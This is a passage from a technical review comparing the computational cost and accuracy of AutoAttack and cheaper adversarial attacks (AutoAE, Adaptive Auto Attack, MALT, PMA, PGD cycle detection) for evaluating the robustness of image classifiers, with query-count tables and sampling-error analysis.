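| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 1,800 | 71.4%, falling to 67.8% | 1,220 to 1,285 | 1,244 |
| FAB, targeted | 2,700 | 67.8% | 1,831 | 1,850 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 67.8% | 3,390 | 3,393 |
| Total | 9,700 | – | About 6,700 | 6,683 |

If the cross-entropy attack does most of the breaking, nearly every image either drops out after about 200 queries or goes through the other 9,500. With $R$ as the measured robust accuracy, written as a fraction, the average number of queries per image is then roughly

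$$Q\approx 200+9500\,R.$$

The formula comes within 1% of the measured totals for all three adversarially trained networks in the study, in both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. It predicts about 6,850 queries per image for a model with a robust accuracy of 70%, and about 1,150 for one with 10%. It underestimates the total when later attacks find many of the adversarial examples. For a network with masked gradients and a measured robust accuracy of 13.5%, it predicts about 1,480 queries per image, but the evaluation used 1,818.

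Croce and colleagues recorded the running times of four RobustBench evaluations, each on one Tesla V100 processor:

| Dataset and network | Norm | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation over four seeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | $\ell_2$ | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 6.6 hours |
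| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | $\ell_\infty$ | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 1.6 hours |

The first two networks have the same architecture. The formula predicts 25% more queries for the second, and its evaluation took 28% longer. The CIFAR-100 network is deeper than either, but its evaluation took little more than half as long as the first network's because so few images survived. The ImageNet run was short partly because it covered 5,000 images instead of 10,000.

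The computation AutoAttack needs is hard to plan for because it depends on the model's robust accuracy, which nobody knows beforehand. Scionis and colleagues instead test ensembles with query limits of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. AutoAttack needs the least computation when a defence has failed badly, as long as the first attack exposes the failure.

### What defence papers spent

Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that AutoAttack's computational budget was similar to the average in the original evaluations of the defences they tested. Individual evaluations differed enormously. The table compares the maximum cost per image of several attacks, counting two queries for each PGD iteration:

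| Evaluation | Starts × iterations | Gradient steps | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack on a 2018 defence that drops neurons at random | 1 × 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD with 20 steps, a common choice in papers on adversarial training | 1 × 20 | 20 | 40 |
| PGD on a 2024 CIFAR-10 defence | 5 × 50 | 250 | 500 |
| AutoAttack | 19 runs of 100, plus Square Attack | 1,900 | 9,700 |
| PGD variant used by Qin and colleagues in 2019 | 180 × 200 | 36,000 | 72,000 |

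Qin and colleagues' attack used about seven times as many queries as AutoAttack's maximum, while 20-step PGD uses less than 0.5% of that maximum. With a range this wide, the mean depends mostly on the few largest values. Croce and Hein's models came from 35 papers. If one paper used 72,000 queries per image, the other 34 would have to average about 7,900 for the overall mean to reach 9,700. That is equivalent to 39 restarts of a 100-iteration PGD attack in each paper. The claim can be right if several other groups also ran very large attacks, but the mean would then be a poor guide to the typical paper.

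Most of the original evaluations were at least as strong as one 200-query run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. But a larger budget helps little if the attack uses the wrong loss. On one of the networks with bilateral adversarial training, five cross-entropy runs (about 1,000 queries) lowered robust accuracy by less than two points compared with a single cross-entropy run, while nine targeted DLR runs (1,800 queries) lowered it by about 40 points. Qin and colleagues' 36,000 gradient steps lowered robust accuracy almost no further than AutoAttack did, probably because their model had few adversarial examples left for either attack to find.

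The 2024 defence in the table, from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), trains networks to have small gradients on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 46.66% under PGD with five restarts of 50 steps, and 39.60% under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network scored 48.85% and 42.05%. PGD, which takes less compute, overestimated robust accuracy by about seven points for both networks, so it still ranked them correctly. But that error is far larger than the gap between the two networks, and it may not be equal for another pair.

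### What each attack adds

Melis and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method to measure their effect. They ran the first attack alone, then the first two, the first three and all four. They repeated this with and without random starting points, and with and without averaging over random transformations. This gives 16 configurations per norm, so three models attacked in two norms had 32 each, and a fourth, attacked only in $\ell_\infty$, had 16.

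Three of the models came from adversarial training: the WideResNet-28-10, a smaller PreActResNet-18 and an XCiT-L12 transformer. The fourth was a ResNet-18 with the defence of Xiao and colleagues, which masks gradients. The table gives the share of the 1,000 images with a known error and the total running time, for the configurations without random starts or averaging:

| Attacks run, $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | ResNet-18 with masked gradients |
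|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6%, 74 s | 38.8%, 20 s | 40.3%, 213 s | 64.3%, 22 s |
| With targeted DLR | 32.2%, 556 s | 41.4%, 139 s | 41.8%, 1,392 s | 75.6%, 193 s |
| With targeted FAB | 32.2%, 1,258 s | 41.4%, 308 s | 41.9%, 3,110 s | 75.6%, 359 s |
| With Square Attack | 32.2%, 2,449 s | 41.4%, 548 s | 41.9%, 6,046 s | 86.5%, 672 s |

On the WideResNet, targeted DLR broke another 36 images. FAB and Square Attack then ran for more than half an hour and broke none. Across the three adversarially trained models, both norms and all settings, these two attacks never broke more than two further images in 1,000, although they took about three quarters of the running time.

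On the model with masked gradients, by contrast, Square Attack added between 9.6 and 10.9 points, depending on the settings, and FAB added nothing. Random starting points raised or lowered the full ensemble's success rate by at most 0.1 points on the adversarially trained models and at most 0.5 points on the one with masked gradients.

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for cases of suspected gradient masking, but it is difficult to know which case applies. RobustBench treats further successes by Square Attack as a warning of masking, and an evaluator who runs only the Auto-PGD attacks won't get that warning.

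The experiment has other limits, some of which are acknowledged in the study. It covers one dataset and 1,000 images, so an attack that finds nothing in them might still break up to about 0.3% of images in general, at 95% confidence. Three similar models can't show how often a new defence will behave like the fourth. The order of the attacks was fixed, so the figures measure what FAB adds after targeted DLR, and FAB's figure would have been higher if it had run second. The study didn't test leaving out FAB while keeping Square Attack, which on the fourth model would probably have saved about a third of the queries at no loss.

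### The same question on 49 models

Croce and Hein's 2020 results cover many more defences and include the robust accuracy under targeted DLR alone and under the full ensemble. The gap between these two accuracies is an upper bound on what FAB and Square Attack added to the two Auto-PGD attacks, because part of the gap may come from the cross-entropy run.

| Gap between targeted DLR and AutoAttack | Models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | MNIST models |
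|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 points | 26 | 1 |
| More than 0.1 and up to 0.3 points | 5 | 0 |
| More than 0.3 and up to 1 point | 4 | 2 |
| More than 1 point | 5 | 6 |

For 26 of the 40 models outside MNIST, the last 7,700 queries per surviving image lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points. This supports the recommendation of Melis and colleagues for ordinary networks, including all six $\ell_2$ models, where those queries did not lower robust accuracy at all. On MNIST, the shortened ensemble would have been a poor choice, since those queries lowered robust accuracy by up to 5.6 points.

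The five large gaps outside MNIST are for the network of Xiao and colleagues, two networks with bilateral adversarial training, adversarial interpolation, and sensible adversarial learning. The published figures for all five were at least 23 points too high, so the attacks that need the most compute helped most on the defences whose own evaluations had most overestimated robust accuracy.

FAB also looks more useful in the 2020 results than in the ablation. It gave a lower robust accuracy than targeted DLR on five CIFAR-10 models. On one of the bilaterally trained networks, FAB alone gave 31.19%, targeted DLR 33.61% and Square Attack 64.22%. FAB probably accounts for much of the ensemble's further reduction to 29.35%. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack was the useful addition and FAB found no adversarial examples. Keeping only one of the two attacks can therefore overestimate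 the robustness of some defences.

### Spending more

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether AutoAttack stops its searches too early, in which case more iterations would find many more errors. They doubled the iterations of the white-box attacks from 100 to 200 on their main ImageNet model, a Swin Transformer with a robust accuracy of 51.58% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255. This raised the maximum number of queries per image by 4,700 and the attack success rate by 0.02 percentage points.

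The "plus" version, which adds restarts and untargeted attacks, raised the success rate by 0.08 points and took more than five times as much computation as the standard version. Most of the extra computation probably came from untargeted FAB, which requires a lot of it with 1,000 classes.

Both checks suggest that the standard budget was large enough for this model. They are much weaker evidence that 51.58% is close to the true value, because they run the same kinds of attack for longer. If masked gradients send a search in the wrong direction, another 100 iterations may not correct it.

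A second run with a new random seed takes as much compute as the first but adds almost no information, since the results barely vary between seeds.

### Testing fewer images

Cost is proportional to the number of images, so testing a tenth of them saves about 90%. The price is sampling error. If the $n$ test images are a random sample and $R$ is the robust accuracy under the chosen attack, the standard error is

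$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the value for the whole population of images. The error is largest at a robust accuracy of 50%:

| Images tested | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 points | ±2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 points |

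Even with the full CIFAR-10 test set, an estimate of the model's accuracy on new photographs of the same kind has a margin of error of about one point. The choice of images affects the estimate far more than the attack's random seed does. For the first network in RobustBench's table of running times, the standard error from 10,000 images is 0.48 points, 30 times the standard deviation between seeds.

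These margins are too wide for comparing two attacks on the same images. An image that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, contributes nothing to the difference between them. If attack A breaks $b$ images that B misses, and B breaks $c$ images that A misses, then the difference in robust accuracy and its standard error are

$$D=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(D)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

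In the ablation, adding targeted DLR raised the success rate on the WideResNet from 28.6% to 32.2%. Both figures come from the same 1,000 images, and the larger ensemble loses none of the earlier successes, so $b=36$ and $c=0$. The gain is therefore 3.6 ± 1.2 points. If the figures came from separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin would be ±4.0 points and the difference could easily be due to chance. The ±1.2 margin covers only how far the gain would carry over to other images, because the 36 additional errors on these 1,000 are known.

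How large a sample needs to be depends on the size of the difference being measured. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images to study how robustness relates to the leakage of training data. At the smallest radius they tested, two versions of one face classifier had robust accuracies of 30.7% and 11.9%. A sampling error of two or three points can't explain a gap of almost 19. The same sample would be too small to rank reliably the closely matched models at the top of RobustBench.

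### Combining several economies

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final layer for robust networks, which classifies an image by its distance from a typical example of each class. To save computation, Wang left out FAB, cut the attack steps from 100 to 40 and tested a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR images. Wang estimated that the resulting robust accuracies, including those of the unmodified networks, were about 0.5 points above RobustBench's.

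For the leading CIFAR-10 model, the shortened test gave 74.1%, compared with 73.71% on the leaderboard. This 0.39-point difference is too small to show how much the shorter attack missed, because even with an identical attack, estimating the full-set result from a random 2,500 of the 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.76 points.

Wang argues that the shortcuts don't affect comparisons between models, because all of them faced the same settings. This holds for the sample of images, which was the same for each network before and after the change, but is less convincing for the weaker attacks. Wang notes that the new layer masks gradients, and attacked it through substitute networks for that reason. With fewer steps and no FAB, the attacks may therefore miss more errors on the modified networks than on the originals.

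The smallest reported gain on CIFAR-100 was 0.4 points, from 42.7% to 43.1%, a net change of ten images out of 2,500. If the two versions gave different results on only 5% of the images, the 95% margin for the difference would be about ±0.9 points, so the gain could be chance even with perfect attacks. The largest CIFAR gain, 5.6 points, is too big for sampling error to explain, and its reliability depends on how good the attacks are.

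An evaluation can be shortened much further and still be accurate on average. To analyse how robustness varies between classes, Croce and colleagues used only targeted DLR with three target classes and 20 iterations each, which takes about 120 queries per image, roughly an eightieth of AutoAttack's maximum. The result differed from the full evaluation by less than half a point on average. Such a test is useful for monitoring a network during development, but because it works on most models, the average hides the rare case in which a short attack fails.

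Testing fewer images can save as much compute as running fewer attacks. For the WideResNet in the ablation, running the full ensemble on about 2,150 images takes as much compute as running the two Auto-PGD attacks on all 10,000. The smaller sample widens the 95% margin from about ±0.9 to ±2.0 points, but the evaluator can calculate this margin in advance, and the error can go in either direction. Dropping attacks can only raise the measured robust accuracy, by an amount nobody knows beforehand. It would have made no difference on this network but would have added about ten points on the one with masked gradients. Testing fewer images is therefore usually the safer way to save compute on an unfamiliar defence.

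## Head-to-head tests of cheaper attacks and automatically built ensembles

Many researchers have tried to replace AutoAttack, rather than shorten it, with a test that needs less compute. Some used an automatic search to choose the attacks in advance, and others repeated the search for each defence. Some let the attack learn from its early results, and some made a single attack stronger or shorter. Attacks chosen in advance give every defence the same test, as AutoAttack does. Attacks that adapt to each defence may find more errors, but they make it harder to know whether two defences faced equally strong attacks.

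### Ensembles chosen in advance by a search

In AutoAttack, each attack starts afresh. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead ran attacks in series, starting each from the previous one's perturbation. The combined perturbation could exceed the allowed radius, so a projection between attacks shrinks or clips it. In one example, an attack that moves the image followed by the fast gradient sign method gave an error rate 26% higher than running the two separately and keeping the better result.

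A genetic algorithm chose the attacks, their order, and the radius and number of iterations for each. It kept a population of candidate series, then combined and mutated them, favouring those that broke many images in few iterations. Under an $\ell_\infty$ constraint, each place in the series can hold one of six attacks or none, with eight radii and eight iteration counts to choose from. A series of three has $(7\times8\times8)^3$, or about 90 million, possible versions.

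Mao and colleagues ran the search once on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and reused the result on other models as a fixed attack. They also repeated the search for each defence, so the attack was not fixed in those tests. They reported that their method was six times faster than AutoAttack.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) reports results for 13 defences, with a separate search run for each. The resulting composite attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on seven defences, the same on four and a higher one on two. The largest gain over AutoAttack was 0.15 points, so even tailoring the search to each defence found little that AutoAttack had missed on these models.

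Liu, Peng and Tang's method, AutoAE, builds an ensemble whose attacks run separately, as in AutoAttack. The five candidate attacks for $\ell_\infty$ are Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, FAB, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and MultiTargeted. The six for $\ell_2$ are these five and a minimum-norm attack. Each attack has eight possible iteration counts, so the $\ell_\infty$ search has 40 combinations of attack and iteration count to choose from.

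The algorithm starts with an empty ensemble $E$. If $Q(E)$ is the share of images that $E$ breaks, each round adds the attack $A$ and length $t$ with the largest gain per iteration:

$$\frac{Q(E\ \text{with}\ A\ \text{for}\ t\ \text{iterations})-Q(E)}{t}$$

In an invented example with 100 images, attack A breaks 30 images after 50 iterations and 34 after 100 iterations, while attack B breaks 36 after 100 iterations.

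1. The gains per iteration are 0.60, 0.34 and 0.36 images, so the algorithm picks the short run of A.
2. Suppose B breaks nine images that the short run of A missed. B then gains 0.09 images per iteration and the long run of A gains 0.04, so the algorithm adds B.
3. If the long run of A still breaks two images that the ensemble has missed, the algorithm adds it as well. It then removes the short run of A, which has become redundant.

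The search stops when no addition helps or when the next one would take the total above 1,000 iterations. Because an image can be broken only once, an attack never adds more to a large ensemble than to a small part of it. From this property, Liu, Peng and Tang proved that the ensemble breaks at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) as many images as the best ensemble of the same total length from the same candidates. The proof covers only the model and images used in the search, not new defences.

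The study tested new defences experimentally. It built one ensemble for each norm, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two deliberately outdated adversarially trained models, which ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. The search took seven rounds for $\ell_\infty$ and produced an ensemble of four attacks, while the $\ell_2$ search took five rounds and produced an ensemble of three. Both ensembles contain the two Auto-PGD attacks and MultiTargeted.

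They then ran these ensembles unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench models, as the leaderboards stood in January 2022:

| Test models | Number | Lower than AutoAttack | Same | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.46 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 15 | 4 | 11 | 3.28 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.07 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.44 points |

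AutoAE never gave a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack, although its designers built it using only two old models. On 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in the first row, it lowered AutoAttack's figure by less than 0.1 points. If an iteration takes two queries, the limit of 1,000 iterations allows about 2,000 queries per image, roughly a fifth of AutoAttack's maximum. AutoAE is also fixed once built, though a different set of candidates would produce a different ensemble with the same name.

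Two of the results need checking. The 3.28-point reduction was on a ResNet-18 that had 67.68% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.40% under AutoAE. Adaptive Auto Attack, another strong attack from 2022, gave 67.64% on what appears to be the same network. Liu, Peng and Tang also built a special ensemble for the leading CIFAR-10 model of the time and reported a robust accuracy of 46.3%, about 20 points below every other result. A later test with 17 attacks, including the same main types, gave 66.52% on that model. The leaderboard never adopted the lower figure, and in April 2026 its best known value for the model was still within 0.13 points of AutoAttack's. The 46.3% figure is most likely due to an error in the experiment. Anyone with the saved adversarial examples could confirm this or rule it out by running the model once on each image.

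AutoAE's candidate attacks also all use gradients. Even if Square Attack, which doesn't, had been a candidate, the search would probably have left it out, because it would have added almost nothing on the two ordinary adversarially trained networks used in the search. An automatic search can only select attacks for weaknesses that occur in the models it is given.

### A new search for each defence

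The opposite approach is to treat every defence as a new problem. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) observes that experts who design adaptive attacks by hand keep reusing the same parts, and it turns these parts into a search space. An algorithm chooses a sequence of attacks, their loss functions and many of their settings, and how to process the network before attacking it. This processing would include using a smooth approximation to a step that has no useful gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did by hand in 2018. Users can add new parts, which the search can combine with the existing ones. The paper reports significantly better results than AutoAttack's.

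The search algorithm is the same for every defence but the resulting attack is not, so this method isn't fixed in AutoAttack's sense. Choosing the attack after seeing the defence is still fair to the defender, because every adversarial example found is a real error, but it makes defences harder to compare. If the search finds an excellent attack for one defence and a mediocre one for another, the second defence will look more robust than it should. A fixed ensemble can also work better on one defence than on another, but a random or incomplete search adds further variation. The search also adds computation, since it may test many attacks that never appear in the final result.

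### An attack that learns during the run

Adaptive Auto Attack keeps the same settings for every model but uses its early successes to guide later attempts. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) combines better starting points with a rule for stopping attacks on difficult images.

PGD usually begins each restart from random pixel changes. An earlier method instead gives every class a random weight between −1 and 1, takes a few large steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and starts the main attack from the resulting point. The starting points then differ in the model's outputs as well as in their pixels.

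Liu, Cheng and colleagues ran this method with 50 restarts on 11 defences and recorded which weights led to successful attacks. On most models, successful starts tended to lower the logit of the true class and raise that of the class the network eventually predicted, as expected. On feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, they tended to raise both logits. On a network trained with manifold regularisation, they raised the true class's logit and lowered that of the eventual wrong class, so the attack did better by first moving away from misclassification. The researchers suspected gradient masking in these models.

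Adaptive Auto Attack uses this pattern as follows.

1. The first restart uses random weights and records those that lead to errors.
2. For each class, the attack adds up the recorded weights and keeps only the sign of the sum.
3. In later restarts, it draws the true class's weight mostly from the side with that sign.
4. It sets the weight of one other randomly chosen class to 0.8 or −0.8, again following the recorded sign, and leaves the remaining weights random.

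The experiments give good evidence that the learned direction matters. With 150 iterations per image, it gave lower robust accuracy than random weights on all 11 models. The difference was between 0.10 and 0.18 points on seven ordinary models, but 2.51 points on adversarial interpolation and 2.24 on manifold regularisation. Reversing the direction made the attack about 13 and 15 points worse than random weights on those two models.

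The second idea is to use less computation on images that the attack seems unlikely to succeed on. At the start of each restart, the attack ranks the images by margin loss and drops those with the lowest loss. It drops none at first, then raises the dropped share by 10 percentage points per restart up to 90%, and finally to 97%. Restarts also lengthen from 25 to 50 iterations, so the images that seem closest to being misclassified get the most iterations.

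The main test covered 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models. Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47, by 0.1 points on average and never by more than half a point. It used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes on average. The saving was much smaller on models with suspected gradient masking:

| CIFAR-10 defence | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, Adaptive Auto Attack | Queries per image, AutoAttack | Queries per image, Adaptive Auto Attack |
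|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.42% | 5,880 | 611 |
| Feature scattering | 36.62% | 36.31% | 3,820 | 1,646 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 36.45% | 36.21% | 3,850 | 1,673 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 34.22% | 34.00% | 3,600 | 1,591 |
| Manifold regularisation | 1.35% | 0.89% | 540 | 333 |

The new attack needed about a tenth of AutoAttack's queries on the first model, but more than two fifths on each of the others. It still gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all of them. This result is more reassuring than success on an ordinary model, because adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial learning are among the defences where targeted DLR alone fell well short of the full AutoAttack ensemble.

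On ImageNet models, the reduction in computation was also smaller, at roughly five times fewer forward passes and three times fewer backward passes. An entry based on the method placed first among 1,681 teams in a 2021 competition for white-box attacks.

### What discarding images can hide

Adaptive Auto Attack counts every image it drops as robust, even if a longer search would have broken it. Whether this matters depends on how well the loss predicts which images will eventually break.

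Liu, Cheng and colleagues checked this on five models. They first attacked every image for up to 2,000 iterations to find which ones would break, then repeated the attack and tracked how those images ranked by loss. They were within the top 60% after 100 iterations, and later within the top 5% and sometimes the top 0.1%. This pattern fits with dropping a few of the lowest-loss images at first and nearly all images at the end.

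The check is partly circular because an image counts as hopeless if the same kind of attack fails for 2,000 iterations, so it can't reveal adversarial examples that this attack would never find. The five models also all came from variations on adversarial training. On a network with a badly distorted loss surface, an image with a very low loss may still have an adversarial example nearby, and the ranking could discard that image early.

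In another experiment, the researchers gave four attacks 500 iterations per image and added first the learned starting directions, then the discarding rule. Adding the rule lowered robust accuracy in all 16 combinations of attack and model, by 0.04 to 1.67 points, with the largest drops on feature scattering. So at a fixed budget, the extra work on promising images found more errors than the discarding rule missed.

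Discarding images could still hide some successes. If Adaptive Auto Attack breaks 20 images that AutoAttack misses and misses ten that AutoAttack breaks, it will report a robust accuracy 0.1 points lower on 10,000 images, even though it may have missed all ten because it discarded them. Running the full search on a random sample of the discarded images would measure this loss directly, with little extra computation.

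Discarding images also affects comparisons between results. Adaptive Auto Attack ranks images against each other and learns starting directions from all of them. Even with fixed settings, it may therefore succeed on an image in a test of 10,000 images and fail on the same image in a test of 1,000. In AutoAttack, the result for each image doesn't depend on the others, apart from random variation.

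### Choosing better target classes

MultiTargeted, which Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2019, targets a new wrong class in each restart, so how well it works may depend on how many classes it tries. Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested a version with three targets at 500 iterations. Of three ordinary models, it was slightly worse than plain PGD on one and at most 0.21 points better on the others. It was 2.06 points better on the feature scattering model.

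On ImageNet, AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, argue that these are often the wrong nine, because a class may have a fairly low logit that rises very quickly as the image changes. Their method ranks a wrong class $j$ by

$$\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla z_j-\nabla z_y\|_2}$$

where $y$ is the class that the network predicts for the original image. The numerator is the gap to close, and the denominator is the speed at which the gap closes in the best direction. If class A is 2 behind with a speed of 1, its estimated distance is 2. If class B is 5 behind with a speed of 10, its estimated distance is only 0.5. AutoAttack's rule would prefer A, and MALT would prefer B.

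For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact $\ell_2$ distance to each class, ignoring the limits on pixel values. FAB uses the same kind of approximation at every iteration, but MALT calculates it only once, at the original image. The ranking is useful on a real network if the gradients stay similar all the way to the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and found that the outputs of two robust image classifiers changed almost linearly over such distances. This assumption is least safe for networks with masked gradients.

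MALT ranks the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on the nine ranked highest. The ranking takes 100 extra backward passes and the attacks take up to 1,800 queries, for a maximum of 1,900 queries per image. In tests on nine leading RobustBench models, MALT was 3.4 to 3.9 times faster than AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and about five times faster on ImageNet. It broke every image that AutoAttack broke and up to seven more per model.

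Those few extra images show that AutoAttack sometimes misses the target class that would make the attack succeed. In one ImageNet example, that class had the 52nd-highest logit. On the one model tested, ranking all the classes gave the same robust accuracy as ranking only the top 100.

Most of MALT's large saving comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack rather than from the new ranking. AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks alone take at most 2,000 queries, about the same as MALT. On CIFAR-10, the ranking can't change which targets the attack tries because there are only nine wrong classes, so MALT is simply targeted Auto-PGD there.

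### The probability margin attack

The best-performing short attack in this group changes the loss. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, take the margin between two probabilities instead of two logits:

$$L=p_{\max}-p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. The gradient is

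$$\nabla L=p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y)+p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max}).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, which pushes the input towards all the wrong classes, while the second term pushes it only towards the leading wrong class. When that class has a low probability, the first term dominates and the search can still move towards any of several wrong classes. The second term gains weight as that probability rises.

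Under ordinary PGD with 100 steps, the new loss gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin on all 29 models tested. On CIFAR-10 it was usually about 0.1 to 0.3 points below the lowest result from the other three losses, but on most ImageNet models it was more than a point below.

The full probability margin attack (PMA) runs for 100 iterations from a random starting point. The first 25 iterations use only one of the two probabilities, and the other 75 use the difference between them. In both stages the step size falls smoothly from $2\varepsilon$ towards zero. The length of the first stage hardly needs tuning, since changing it to 15, 20 or 30 iterations altered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points on six models.

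PMA takes about 200 queries per image. Its robust accuracy estimate was lower than AutoAttack's on two of the 29 models, equal on one and higher on the rest by at most 0.37 points. On a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.44%, PMA gave 67.33% and AutoAttack 67.31%. The 2026 mixture of losses by Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave 67.67% in its own test of what appears to be the same network. That test also used one untargeted run, so PMA is a strong choice even compared with this newer method.

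Xie and colleagues timed PMA and AutoAttack against one ImageNet model on 10,000 images. PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328, about 31 times as long. Differences in query counts explain only part of this gap. AutoAttack would need about 27 times as many queries as PMA for a model with 54% robust accuracy, but only about nine times as many here, because the model still classified only about one image in six correctly under attack.

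The timing came from a larger test on a million web photographs without class labels. An attack counted as successful if it changed the model's prediction. AutoAttack would have taken months on the full set, so the researchers compared it with the faster attacks on 10,000 of the images. On five models, the robust accuracy estimates from PMA were 0.10 to 0.76 points above those from AutoAttack, while the estimates from PGD with cross-entropy were 3.5 to 12.8 points above. PMA therefore makes it possible to get a fairly accurate estimate from a test of this size, which would otherwise have no usable one.

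PMA computes its loss from softmax probabilities, so very large logits can make its gradient vanish, as they do with cross-entropy. The results on the 29 models don't show this weakness, but PMA used alone would probably be useless against the network of Atzmon and colleagues.

Adding targeted Auto-PGD to PMA reduces this risk, because targeted Auto-PGD can use DLR. Xie and colleagues call the combination PMA+ and recommend it for evaluating new defences. It amounts to AutoAttack with PMA in place of the cross-entropy run and without FAB and Square Attack. On all 29 models, PMA+ gave a robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack did, and it took about a quarter of the time.

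They also combined PMA with 16 other gradient-based attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of these, robust accuracy under all 17 attacks was only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. On the tenth, which mixes the outputs of two classifiers, it was 0.99 points lower. This is good evidence that, for ordinary robust networks, adding more attacks of the same general kind would reduce measured robust accuracy very little.

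### Stopping PGD when it repeats itself

Stopping an attack once it can no longer succeed also saves computation. PGD with a fixed step size always makes the same move from the same point, so once it revisits a point, it repeats the same loop. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, stop the attack when this happens.

The program stores a hash of each perturbation, because storing the perturbations themselves would take too much memory, and stops when a hash repeats. It also stops as soon as it finds a misclassification, which several popular libraries did not do. The result is the same as that of a full PGD run, because a repeating cycle of perturbations cannot produce a new misclassification.

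The researchers tested 12 robust models with up to 1,000 iterations per image. Cycle detection removed 42% to 96% of the iterations on ten models and less than 2% on the other two, where PGD rarely cycled. On an ImageNet ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, images that survived the attack took an average of 91 iterations instead of 1,000. Successful attacks took a median of two or three iterations on every model.

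Cycle detection doesn't work with Auto-PGD, because Auto-PGD's next move depends on the previous move and the current step size as well as the current point. Cycle detection makes PGD faster but not more accurate, and the user still has to choose the step size and the loss.

Doldo and colleagues argue that plain PGD is accurate enough to be useful, since the robust accuracy it measures on ImageNet is typically within one point of the RobustBench figure. The gap was up to three points on CIFAR-10 and up to seven on CIFAR-100. However, the ImageNet figures being compared come from different sets of images. Judging by their iteration counts, Doldo and colleagues tested on all 50,000 validation images, while RobustBench uses a sample of 5,000 on which the models do better.

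Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on four of the same networks, and their ordinary accuracies match those of Doldo and colleagues to within 0.01 points, so the test images were probably the same:

| ImageNet model | PGD, up to 1,000 iterations | AutoAttack, apparently the same images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.15% | 56.42% | 1.73 points |
| Swin-L | 59.27% | 57.26% | 2.01 points |
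| ViT-B with a convolutional first stage | 55.03% | 52.66% | 2.37 points |
| MixedNUTS | 67.52% | 58.31% | 9.21 points |

The typical error is therefore about two points, but it can be much larger. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, appears to be the most robust of the four by more than eight points under PGD, but its lead is only about one point under AutoAttack.

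Doldo and colleagues also report that PGD often beats Auto-PGD, but some of their figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They measured 69.35% robust accuracy for Carmon and colleagues' network under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts, whereas Croce and Hein had obtained 61.74% with a single run. More restarts can't make an attack nearly eight points weaker, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way. Xie and colleagues found Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at least as strong as PGD on all ten of their CIFAR-10 models, with a difference of at most 0.4 points.

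### How the claims compare

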